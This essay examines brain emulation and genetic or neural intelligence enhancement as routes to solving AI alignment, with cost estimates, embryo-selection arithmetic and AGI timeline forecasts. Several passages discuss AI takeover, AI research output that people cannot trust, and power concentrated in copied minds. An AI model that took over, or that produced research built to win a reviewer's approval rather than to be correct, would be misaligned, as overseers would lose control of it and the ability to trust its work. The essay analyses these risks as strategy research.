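In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported the claim and contrasted the fly's 125,000 or more neurons with the 302 in OpenWorm. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a far more modest result, in which the team joined Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, events such as touching sugar activate sensory neurons in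 the model. The program then reads a few output neurons and converts their activity into commands such as "turn" or "groom". The team chose some of these conversions by hand, and the visual activity shown prominently in the video had little effect on the fly's behavior.

In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command into leg movements. Eon's system contains none of these neurons. Instead, it moves the body with controllers that other researchers had already trained to imitate walking flies. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

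Two weeks after the announcement, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team connected a network based on the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body, as The Transmitter reports in *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. After training, the network could make the fly walk. *The digital sphinx* shows that lifelike movement is very weak evidence that a brain model is right, though it doesn't show that Eon's model is wrong. Shiu's comparison with real flies is much better evidence for Eon's model, and it predates the video.

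### Fly, mouse, human

An adult fly has about 140,000 neurons, a mouse 70 million and a human 86 billion. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Researchers who had emulated a fly perfectly would still have to scale up by a factor of about 600,000 to emulate a human.

| Animal | Neurons | Best map by 2025 | Storage for one scan, in terabytes | Cost of a map at $100 per neuron |
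|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Whole nervous system | 4–12 | $30,000 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | 80 | $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | 1 million | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | 2–2.8 billion | $8.6 trillion |

The storage figures are Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates for images at 10-nanometre resolution. The last column multiplies the number of neurons by $100, roughly what recent work on young zebrafish has cost per neuron. That rate is probably too low for mammals, whose neurons are larger and more complex.

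The mouse sample, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The consortium also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse before scanning the tissue, so researchers can compare wiring with activity. But by January 2025 people had corrected the tracing of only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals between cells. The first release of the human sample, which surgeons had removed from an epilepsy patient, included 104 fully corrected cells out of some 16,000.

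Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost anywhere from $100 million to billions of dollars. One current project aims to image up to ten cubic millimetres in five years with two large microscopes. They estimate that imaging the whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes, though simple scaling from the project's figures suggests about 90.

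The past fall in costs gives a very rough idea of when mouse and human brains could be mapped. The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and the price per neuron has halved about every five years since 1986. A mouse map for $1 billion would require $14 per neuron, which the trend reaches around 2040. A human map for $10 billion would require 12 cents per neuron, which it reaches in the late 2070s. These dates cover only the first two steps and assume progress continues at its average rate. Recent progress has been much faster. Between 2018 and 2021, better software cut the human work of reconstructing a fly neuron from about 11 hours to 19 minutes.

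Money and software may not solve the third step. No foreseeable technique will record every neuron in a mouse at useful speed, because brain tissue scatters light and hides everything deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. In people, a probe inserted during surgery picks up about a hundred neurons at once. Modellers would therefore have to infer how each cell behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, using rules learned from worms, fish and flies. Nobody yet knows whether any such rules hold in mammals. Newer microscope methods that swell the tissue and label its proteins should help, because they show some of the molecules that electron microscopes miss.

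Computing power looks like a smaller obstacle. Emulating a mouse brain with simple neuron models takes about 0.1 petaflops (a hundred trillion operations per second), which a single modern AI chip can deliver. It also takes one or two terabytes of memory, which is more than a single chip holds. If each human neuron needs as much memory as a mouse neuron, one emulated person would fill the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 such chips. AI companies already run larger clusters. More detailed cell models would need more chips, and the chips would have to exchange signals quickly enough to stay in sync.

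### Why emulate an alignment researcher?

An emulation of a known person would have a track record, unlike an AI built to do research. Colleagues could talk to her, judge her work as they had before, and expect her to care about roughly the same things she did in life. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed possible advantages of emulation over AI, including inherited human motives, a better understanding of what the system could do, and a slower transition to superhuman ability.

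An emulation could also save time. Yudkowsky gave the first developer of AGI two years at most. In that time, an emulated researcher who ran a hundred times faster than a living one would do up to two hundred years of thinking. A team of such researchers might finish Soares's century of work in a year.

This arithmetic is optimistic, because experiments on AI systems take as long as the computers need, however fast the researcher thinks. A thousand copies would also fill between 4.5 and 9 million chips at the memory estimate above. And a fast copy of a person is no wiser than the original, so emulations running at a hundred times human speed could spend five weeks repeating the ten-year argument over whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right and still not settle it. This is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares talk about smarter people, and see uploading as a way to get them.

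### Unfaithful copies and powerful ones

The case for trusting an emulation depends on its accuracy. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so even a perfect copy would soon diverge from the original. They asked only that an emulation behave as the person might have with slightly different noise. But a model with the wrong settings could pass every test its makers thought of and then fail in a new situation, just as a model of a worm can crawl correctly for the wrong reasons. If the error were in the cells that govern empathy or fear, the emulation might be a capable researcher with damaged values.

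Small errors in an emulation could also add up. An emulation that stayed sane for a week of tests might not stay sane for two hundred subjective years, and no human has ever lived that long for comparison. Developers could not compare it with the original person either, since the scan would have destroyed her brain. They are still in a better position than they would be with an AGI. They know what a healthy person is like, and an emulation that runs at ordinary speed is not superhuman, so its failures are less likely to be lethal.

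However, early failures might be terrible for the emulation. Someone can agree to a scan before she dies, but she can't know what a faulty copy of her would experience, and the copy can't agree before it exists. Somebody would also have to decide whether an operator may pause the copy, duplicate it, or delete it when the project ends. The two main technical surveys, one from Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop and the other by Zanichelli and colleagues, set these ethical questions aside.

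Copying would also concentrate power. A company with a million fast copies of one loyal employee would not need anyone else's cooperation. In a 2010 paper for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override other people's values, but they might also solve global coordination problems that ordinary people can't. The second possibility resembles Bensinger's later suggestion that trusted emulations could watch over AI projects everywhere.

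### Would brain research produce AGI first?

Another objection is that even if emulation would be safe, the research behind it could help somebody build an AI that resembles a brain without being a copy of anyone. Researchers would learn a great deal about how brains learn before they completed an emulation, and part of that knowledge could be enough to build such an AI. It might have much of a brain's ability and none of a person's values. Bostrom argued in 2014 that a push for emulation might produce brain-inspired AI instead, just as engineers built aeroplanes long before anyone could build a working bird. He added that even if emulations came first, people would still need to get AI right, because they would face a second dangerous transition when somebody built an AI that surpassed the emulations.

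Sandberg and Bostrom had listed the same spillover as a benefit in 2008, writing that partial results would be useful for pattern recognition and AI. Their hypothesis that nobody needs to understand the whole brain somewhat weakens the objection, because a project that only copies parts might never discover the principles behind them. But once a complete parts list was public, other people would study it. As a small example, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues have already built an artificial network based on the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. They did this to understand the fly, but an engineer could use the same method to design a better camera.

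The objection that brain research could hasten AGI is much weaker than it was in 2014. Developers have since made AI far more capable by training ever larger networks with gradient descent, without a map of the brain. If they reach AGI this way within a few years, brain research can bring the date forward only slightly. The objection would matter more if progress in AI stalled, or if governments stopped the training of larger models but did not restrict neuroscience.

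For now, AI contributes more to emulation research than it gains from it. AI tools trace neurons, find synapses and compress brain scans. Faster AI progress therefore brings emulation closer, but an AI that could complete the remaining work quickly may itself be close to AGI.

### Where MIRI and the emulation researchers disagree

Before 2020, for example in its 2017 strategy, MIRI treated emulation as a possible solution that would probably come too late. Shulman's paper shows that people at MIRI had also thought about what emulations might do with their power.

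After its own research failed, MIRI came to favour emulation more but was no more hopeful about when it would arrive. Soares proposed that researchers pursue emulation and cognitive enhancement instead of building AGI from scratch, and MIRI's 2024 update described the risks of doing so as "far lower". Yudkowsky and Soares no longer saw emulation as merely a backup, since they now wanted to leave alignment to smarter people. But most of the MIRI researchers polled in autumn 2023 expected AGI in less than ten years.

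Eon is the most optimistic about the time needed, describing emulation as "an engineering sprint, not a decades-long research program". Much of the fly neuroscience community had thought that uploading even a fly was probably decades away, and *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* predicts years of patient measurement of single cells before anyone does it. This is partly a dispute about feasibility, because it depends on how much biological detail an emulation needs. A well-funded company could move fast if wiring and a few general rules are enough, but not if modellers have to measure thousands of cell types one by one. Shiu's results are some evidence that wiring and general rules are enough, while the worm is some evidence that the detailed measurements are needed.

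Zanichelli and colleagues don't commit to either. They want complete recordings, maps and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, to find out which details matter before anyone funds a mouse project. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, so more money and staff could plausibly speed it up greatly.

Bostrom's and Shulman's worries are about safety, and would remain even if emulation already worked. MIRI's leaders are less worried about its safety, at least compared with AGI's, and disagree with Eon mainly about how long emulation will take. They could be wrong about how fast emulation will advance and still be right that AGI will be built first. Even if researchers emulated a mouse brain by 2040, they would have to repeat the work on a human brain, which has 1,200 times as many neurons, almost none of which they could record.

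## Could enhanced humans solve alignment in time?

Enhancing a person avoids the hardest part of emulation, which is reconstructing a working brain. Soares gave the genetic version two sentences in his July 2022 essay. "I doubt we have the time, but sure, go for superbabies," he wrote, calling the idea as dignified as any other attempt to avoid the hard problem. He doubted only the timing, since an enhanced child has to grow up before she can do research.

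Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, set out the options in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He wants to create many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above the average, which would be an IQ of about 205 if any test could measure it. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance. Benson-Tilsen set the goal so high because he thinks alignment involves philosophical problems that people alive today can't solve in the few decades available.

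### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs and transfers one or more of the embryos to the mother. A company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of a very large number of genetic variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence. On average, they gain

expected gain = (expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution) × (spread of predicted scores among the embryos)

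The best of ten embryos would, on average, be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. In a 2014 paper, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. Full siblings would differ by about this much if genes accounted for half of the variation in IQ, because the genetic variance among siblings is half that of the population (15 × √(0.5/2) = 7.5). Selecting the best embryo would then gain 11.5 points if the company could predict perfectly. If its score has a correlation of 0.3 with the true genetic value, the gain falls to about 3.5 points.

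A correlation of 0.3 was about right for the predictors of the late 2010s, which explained about 5% of the variation in IQ. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the gain would be even smaller, about 2.5 IQ points. They also studied large families with grown children, and in most of them the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

Predictors have improved since then. Benson-Tilsen cites a public one that explains more than 12% of the variation, which implies a spread of about 3.7 points among siblings and a gain of 5.7 points from ten embryos. *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer GeneSmith and his co-founder kman, calculates a similar gain of about six points, and its figures imply a spread of roughly four points.

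| Embryos | Expected highest draw | Gain with perfect prediction (spread 7.5) | Gain with a spread of 4 | GeneSmith and kman's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 4.7 | – |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 10.5 |

Making ten times as many embryos adds only about four points. A typical round of IVF produces about five embryos, and the best one may not lead to a birth. The gain will also be smaller than these figures if part of a predictor's accuracy comes from the home, which choosing a different embryo doesn't change. Parents who pass on certain genes may also give their children more books or better schools.

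Parents can already buy IQ predictions for their embryos. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025) reports that the startup Nucleus began offering them in mid-2025, and that a competitor, Herasight, followed with a predictor it said was worth 6 to 9 IQ points. GeneSmith's *The Practical Guide to Superbabies* (2026) opens with the story of a friend's son, who was born after his parents read an earlier post about genetic screening of embryos.

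Selection that adds six IQ points will not produce the people Benson-Tilsen wants. But if nearly everyone used it, and the average rose by six points while the spread stayed the same, about five times as many people would have an IQ above 160. If only 2% of children were selected this way, the number would rise by about 8%. None of these children could help soon, since a baby conceived in late 2026 will turn 25 in 2052.

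### Selecting many times before a birth

Breeders get large changes by selecting over many generations, but a human generation takes decades. Researchers might shorten this to months in the laboratory by turning cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combining these to make new embryos, and selecting again. If selecting the best of ten embryos gained six points in the first round, five rounds would gain less than 30, because each round uses up some of the variation that selection depends on.

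Benson-Tilsen prefers a version that works with cells and needs no embryo until the end. When the body makes eggs and sperm, it shuffles each parent's chromosomes and puts half of them into each cell. Researchers would trigger this process in cells grown in a dish, choose the cells with the best scores, fuse them in pairs, and repeat. He estimates that this could raise a genome's score by more than ten standard deviations for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work. Since the score only partly predicts IQ, he expects about a third of that gain to appear in IQ itself, or about 50 points.

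Fifty points is about half of his goal. The rest would have to come from parents whose genes put them three or four standard deviations above average, or from better genetic predictors.

The main obstacle is the cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry a particular pattern of marks, and an embryo without it may not develop normally. Nobody fully understands which pattern a healthy human embryo needs or how to give it to a cell grown in a dish. Several startups are trying to make human eggs from stem cells, mainly for couples who can't otherwise have children. One of them, Conception, had raised $38 million by early 2025, according to GeneSmith and kman.

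### Editing embryos

Embryo selection relies on chance to combine good variants, while editing would insert them directly. GeneSmith and kman calculate that choosing the best of 500 embryos would produce a child about 12 IQ points above its parents, but that making 500 edits to one embryo would add about 50 points.

Nobody can make nearly that many edits. A gene editor injected into a newly fertilised egg has about a day before the cells start to multiply, which GeneSmith and kman think is enough for perhaps five edits. In 2023 they estimated that an intelligence variant changes IQ by about 0.2 points on average, so five average edits would add about one point. They therefore want to edit stem cells over many rounds, check the result after each round, and only then make an embryo. As of early 2025, the record for stem cells was about ten edits.

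The second step depends on a discovery that the biologist Sergiy Velychko published in December 2023. He changed one amino acid in a protein used to create stem cells, and the resulting cells seem able to form a whole animal. In mice, embryos from one line of these cells led to live births 90% of the time. But the cells lost some of the epigenetic marks they need, and nobody had yet grown a monkey from them. Velychko needed $4 million for the first monkey experiments, and GeneSmith had raised about $100,000 for him.

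Editing also requires more precise knowledge than selection does. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a variant may predict intelligence merely because it sits near one that affects it. This doesn't matter when choosing between embryos, because the whole stretch of DNA is inherited together, but editing only the predictive variant would have no useful effect. James Lee, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, raised this problem in Genetic Literacy Project's *Could CRISPR gene editing design babies with superior intelligence?* (2016). He thought editing could in principle raise an embryo's expected intelligence considerably, but that researchers couldn't reliably find the sites responsible.

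GeneSmith and kman try to allow for this uncertainty in their model, but its estimates can still be wrong. Two weeks after publishing, they cut their estimate of how much editing could lengthen life to a third of the original figure because they had misread how a study reported its results. GeneSmith also has a financial interest in this kind of editing because he runs a startup that develops it.

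In the United States, a clause in Congress's annual spending bill bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to edit embryos that will become children. More than a dozen other countries have no such ban. GeneSmith and kman expect clinics to start with single edits that prevent serious inherited diseases, so even a quick change in the law would not immediately lead to enhancement.

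### Changing adults

If researchers could enhance adults, they wouldn't have to wait for children to grow up. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (GeneSmith and kman, 2023) proposed to "make alignment researchers smarter, then kindly ask those researchers to solve alignment". Doctors would inject tiny bubbles of fat, much like those in some COVID-19 vaccines, into the patient's blood. Each bubble would carry instructions for making a gene editor, and a molecule on the bubble's surface would help it pass from the blood into the brain. Without such help, most of the bubbles end up in the liver.

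GeneSmith and kman estimated how much of the benefit would be lost compared with perfect edits to an embryo. They assumed that half of the edits would succeed in an average brain cell, and that an average variant would have half its usual effect, because some genes do their work before birth or in childhood. They also assumed that current tools can reach 90% of the variants, that 98% of these are in safe places to edit, and that accidental damage costs 5% of the benefit. This leaves

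0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21

of the original gain. With the data available in 2023, perfect edits to an embryo would have added about 30 points, so an adult would gain about six. They calculated that 2,500 edits could add more than 100 points if geneticists had DNA and test scores from three million people. Benson-Tilsen is much less hopeful, and puts an optimistic ceiling on adult editing at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points.

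The largest uncertainty is the assumption that variants edited in adults keep half their effect. One gene that young brain cells use as they move into place is about eighty times less active at age 27 than at its peak before birth, so editing it in an adult would probably do nothing. Other genes stay active throughout life. Polygenic scores can't show how much effect would remain, because they come from people who had their variants from conception. A reader who later reviewed GeneSmith and kman's proposal thought that 1% to 20% of the effect might remain, and did not believe the proposal could raise adult intelligence substantially.

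The gene editors would also have to reach most of the brain's roughly 200 billion cells. Different cells would receive different sets of edits, but this might not matter, since an ordinary neuron already has about 1,500 random mutations by the age of 45. GeneSmith gave himself a 10% chance of having a treatment ready for human testing within five years, by the end of 2028.

Brain–computer interfaces use electrodes to exchange signals with neurons. They already let paralysed people control a computer, but Benson-Tilsen points out that nobody knows how to write a program whose output would help a brain think. He sees more promise in connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, for example with fast artificial links between distant regions of one person's brain, or between two people. Present implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he guesses that a large effect on one person's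 thinking would need more than a million. Linking two people might need a hundredth as many, though he isn't sure it would make them much better at philosophy. The electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, which would be unacceptable with a million of them.

| Method | Possible gain in IQ points | Main obstacle | When the person could start work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | About 6 with ten embryos | None, but the gain is small | 20 to 25 years after birth |
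| Repeated selection in the laboratory | About 50 | Making healthy embryos from cells grown in a dish | 20 to 25 years after birth, once the method works |
| Embryo editing | About 50 with 500 edits | Making hundreds of accurate edits, finding the right sites, and turning the cells into a healthy embryo | 20 to 25 years after birth, once the method works |
| Adult gene editing | About 6 with 2023 data, perhaps 30 to 45 at best | Reaching the whole brain, and the unknown effect of editing after development | Soon after treatment, if it has any effect |
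| Brain interfaces | Unknown | Far too few connections, and damage to neurons | After surgery and a period of learning |

The methods most likely to produce a large gain take a generation, and the faster ones may not work. GeneSmith and kman largely agree with Soares about the timing, although they are trying to develop the technology. They see a greater than 50% chance that AI takes over before the first heavily edited children grow up, and think their work will be strategically important in perhaps 10–20% of possible futures. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably enough time.

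### Why abler people might succeed

Yudkowsky hopes that if the enhanced children grow up in time, some of them could solve alignment, which he doesn't expect the present generation to do. Benson-Tilsen argues for this in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA means human intelligence amplification. He compares alignment to building a nuclear reactor. Piling up material that melts down is much easier than building something that heats up safely and produces electricity, mostly because the safe reactor requires more understanding.

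He adds that people trying to build a safe AI may get no second chance, so they have to work out much more in advance than people who only want a powerful one. If so, more intelligence helps alignment more than it helps AI development. This is a good argument if alignment depends on theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but a weaker one if researchers can learn most of what they need from experiments on safe systems, as Christiano expects, because experiments also take money, computers and time.

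Some evidence suggests that ability keeps mattering near the top of the ordinary range. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues followed Americans who scored in the top 1% in mathematics at about age 13. Even within this group, those with higher scores later earned more doctorates and patents. But they worked in established fields, where universities and companies could recognise good work, while alignment researchers still disagree about what good work looks like. A more intelligent person might settle the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano, or might produce a third theory that nobody else can judge.

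That last problem is a milder form of the one with using AIs as researchers. People may have to trust an enhanced researcher's work without fully understanding it, but she is human, they have known her since childhood, and nobody trained her to produce whatever a reviewer would approve. If the programme produced many such people, colleagues of similar ability could also check her work.

### Beyond anyone who has lived

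The predicted gains assume that the effects of genetic variants add up, which works well within the ordinary range of IQ. Taken literally, GeneSmith and kman's 2023 model implies that someone with every favourable variant would have an IQ of about 900, which neither of them believes. Nobody knows where the assumption stops holding, because nobody has data from the range that matters. Only about one person in a billion should be six standard deviations above the average, so perhaps eight such people are alive, and no test could identify them.

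GeneSmith and kman answer that breeders have made broiler chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by bringing existing variants together. This is good evidence that a trait can move far outside its natural range. But breeders did it over many generations and could weigh the birds in each one. Geneticists who aimed at an IQ of 200 in one step would be relying on a genetic score fitted to ordinary people, many of whom took a short and rather unreliable test. When people take the test in UK Biobank, the main British database, twice, their two results have a correlation of only about 0.61.

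Improving the test scores would help with ordinary differences but not with extreme ones. A variant might raise scores by making people faster or more careful, which helps with a timed puzzle but may do little for a problem philosophers have failed to solve for centuries. GeneSmith and kman recommend that the first edited generation stay close to the natural range. That would be sensible, but it would probably mean stopping somewhat short of Benson-Tilsen's goal until the children grew up and researchers could see how well the predictions worked.

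### What else would change?

Evolution had a long time to raise human intelligence, so it would probably have already made any simple change that did so without drawbacks. Benson-Tilsen discusses this argument under the name "Algernon's law", after a short story about a man and a mouse whose enhanced intelligence does not last. He lists several ways around the law. For example, a larger or busier brain needs more food, which was a serious problem for early humans but is a trivial one now. Natural selection is also too weak to remove every slightly harmful mutation, so part of the gain in intelligence might come from removing them.

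The genetic evidence is fairly reassuring. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues found that variants associated with higher intelligence tend to go with a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and attention deficit disorder, and with a higher risk of autism. A small shift in these risks might not matter for a couple choosing among ten embryos, but it could matter a great deal for a child with hundreds of edits, because the edits would add up for autism risk as well as for intelligence.

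Some harms of gene editing appear only in unusual conditions. One immune variant became much more common in Denmark during the plague because it helped people survive, but it now raises the risk of Crohn's disease. An editor who looked only at present-day patients would remove it and leave the child less protected in a future epidemic. Editors also sometimes change the wrong piece of DNA. Embryo selection avoids these accidents, since the parents could have had any of the embryos anyway.

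Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who studies reproductive technology, told Fortune for *Silicon Valley sets its sights on building the perfect baby* (2025) that scientists "know almost nothing about" intelligence and similar traits. He is largely right about how the genetic variants work, but his claim is too strong for prediction, because current genetic scores predict part of the difference between people. Researchers who don't know how a genetic change raises a score will find it hard to foresee its other effects.

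### Judgement, and the race to build AI

An enhanced person might also use her ability to build AGI faster. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this is a real danger and gives several replies. In one, he asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk. If not, he argues, it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so raising it would probably help. This is the reversal test, which Bostrom used to defend enhancement in general.

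The test is less decisive here than it looks. Someone who thinks a small number of very able people are driving AI progress could reasonably answer yes to the first question, since without those people AGI would arrive later and everyone else would have more time to prepare. Whether that answer is right depends on whether alignment or capabilities research gains more. As with automated research, speeding up both equally would not change which one finishes first.

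Benson-Tilsen also expects more intelligent AI developers to see the danger more clearly. He thinks most leaders of AI research don't want everyone to die, and would stop if they fully understood where their work was heading. But in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction, and they kept building it. They may not have understood the danger as well as an enhanced person would, but competition between the companies is probably a large part of why they continued, and greater intelligence would not remove that competition.

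His argument about social pressure is better. AI researchers can now dismiss warnings from people who know less about AI than they do. They would find it harder to dismiss thousands of enhanced people who were plainly more able and better informed, if nearly all of them agreed that nobody should build AGI. But enhanced people might not agree on this. Yudkowsky long ago gave up his early belief that greater intelligence would make machines more moral, and there is no obvious reason to assume it would make people more moral.

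Some people object that the world needs wisdom more than IQ. Benson-Tilsen replies that wisdom is also a difficult use of the mind and would improve with a better brain. This is plausible for the ability to foresee consequences, but less so for patience, kindness or a willingness to admit mistakes, which polygenic scores for intelligence don't measure. A reader of *How to Make Superbabies* worried that people far above the present range of intelligence might treat everyone else as people now treat animals. Another reader thought this unlikely, because the enhanced people would be a minority who could still have children with everyone else, and people with very high IQs today have not dismissed those below the average.

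### Children who did not ask for it

An embryo can't consent to being enhanced, as an adult can to a brain implant. Benson-Tilsen counts this as a drawback of his preferred method, and suggests that researchers could also select for good health and a stable mind. Parents already make many decisions that their children can't consent to, including whom to have them with. Choosing between embryos is fairly similar, but making hundreds of edits with a new technique is much more like enrolling a child in a medical experiment, and she could pass the edits on to her own children.

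The purpose makes the problem worse, because a programme to produce alignment researchers would choose embryos for everyone else's sake, whereas parents who choose an embryo for its health do so for the child's. The organisers could not decently force anyone to do the work, so they would need many more children than researchers. If one in a hundred chose to work on alignment, a team of a hundred would require 10,000 births. At Benson-Tilsen's very rough figure of $100,000 each, the laboratory work would cost about $1 billion, an amount AI companies spend in days.

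If only rich families could afford genetic enhancement, it would add to the advantages their children already have. Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement has to be widely available, partly because a majority of enhanced people could restrain the few who misuse their abilities. Many people also associate any attempt to improve human genes with the eugenics movements of the twentieth century, in which governments sterilised and killed people they considered inferior. Voluntary choices by parents are very different, but social pressure could make those choices less free once most other children had been selected or edited as embryos. Of all the methods, genetic enhancement of embryos is the one Benson-Tilsen expects to work, though he also considers it the most politically contentious.

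## How much do the verdicts depend on when AGI arrives?

The main argument against enhancing people is that the enhanced children would still be growing up when somebody builds AGI. The strength of this objection depends on when AGI arrives, and MIRI's leaders have seldom given a numerical forecast. Several well-known forecasters sharply revised their forecasts in November 2026, after an outside assessment of Anthropic led them to expect that AI could take over AI research as early as 2027.

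### From a deadline to a date

In MIRI's 2020 update, Soares wrote that the alignment field "is working under a deadline". He thought the 2017 research directions had moved too slowly "given our sense of how far off AGI may be", but he did not say how far off MIRI thought it was.

Carlsmith had put the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, put it at about 77%. He gave an 85% chance that people would be able to build dangerously capable AI by 2070. If so, he gave a 95% chance that aligned versions would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use, and a 95% chance that the misaligned ones would then cause a catastrophe. He said that most of the remaining 23% comes from the first step, and that he would give much better odds if AGI arrived after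 2070.

Soares had several reasons for the 85%. AI had plausibly come further since 1970 than it still had to go. Fifteen years earlier, people had said that AGI was far off because computers couldn't recognise images or play Go. Computers could now do both, and sceptics struggled to name the next obstacle. He argued that experts can usually point to specific technical hurdles when a technology is very far away. He also thought AGI might need less computing power than a human brain. When he adjusted his beliefs so that progress would be faster than he expected as often as it was slower, he ended up expecting a lot of it. He did not claim that AGI was imminent, though he would not have been shocked to learn that some group was on the brink. He thought it might take two, ten or twenty years to reach that point.

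Carlsmith replied that people can name the hurdles for a fast interstellar spacecraft because they understand roughly how one would work. Nobody understands AGI that well, so a lack of named hurdles is weak evidence that none exist. He also thought it plausible that after more than fifty years of good neuroscience, researchers had done less than half the work needed for brain emulation, and said AI might turn out the same way. Five years later this comparison looks poor because AI has advanced much faster than emulation, but his point about hurdles still holds.

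MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, using a definition of AGI from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median estimate was 9 years, or 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years, raised by one researcher who expected AGI to take 52. The poll measured how much the researchers differed but not how unsure each of them was. MIRI described its general view as very uncertain. It thought AGI might be only a few years away and no longer thought it likely to be thirty or more years away.

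### Which verdicts would more time change?

In his comments to Carlsmith, Soares expected alignment to be just hard enough that nobody could finish it in the time between the first team building AGI and the next team doing so. Time therefore affects all his verdicts, but some much more than others.

The case against the human routes depends almost entirely on when AGI arrives. MIRI's leaders otherwise prefer these routes to building AGI, and would presumably make them their main plan if they knew that AGI was eighty years away.

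Time also matters a great deal for research on the foundations of agency, which Soares expected to take a century at its past pace. He allowed that it might go faster if early breakthroughs led to others, or if one of fifty researchers succeeded where three to six had not. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update thought people might solve alignment within ten years. The commenter guessed that only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach, and pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein made rapid progress with different concepts. The century is much less certain than the 25 years an enhanced child needs, because new ideas and more researchers can't speed up a childhood.

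For interpretability, time is only part of the problem. Soares wanted researchers to aim to understand minds well enough to rebuild the first AGI in whatever time they had after somebody made it. If AGI arrived later, they would have more years to improve their tools beforehand, but not necessarily more time afterwards. The delay also wouldn't guarantee that the tools kept working through a sharp left turn.

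The date of AGI matters least to the case against having AI do alignment research, because MIRI's main objection is that people couldn't trust the results. An AI able to do the work would probably arrive shortly before AGI, whether that happens in 2028 or 2060. The extra decades would help if people used them to get better at judging research. Soares told Carlsmith that the endgame begins once AI contributes significantly to AI progress, and that how well prepared people are at that point matters much more than whether the endgame lasts three months or three years.

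### What forecasters expected in 2026

By Soares's standard, the endgame may already have begun. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has repeatedly revised its forecasts. For most of the year it mainly predicted when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

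In August the AI Futures Project published a simple way to make this forecast. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers at AI companies 2 times as fast, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain (the speedup minus one) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings. He thought it doubled every five months, so the coder would arrive in about 21 months, or mid-2028. The date depends heavily on his estimates. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, the coder would arrive in 15 months. If it doubled every five months but the present speedup were only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, the coder would take 44 months.

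METR then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after its researchers had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), on the company's own index of benchmark results. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. The rest did not come from faster growth in computing power.

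Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also put a 35–65% chance on AI surpassing top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

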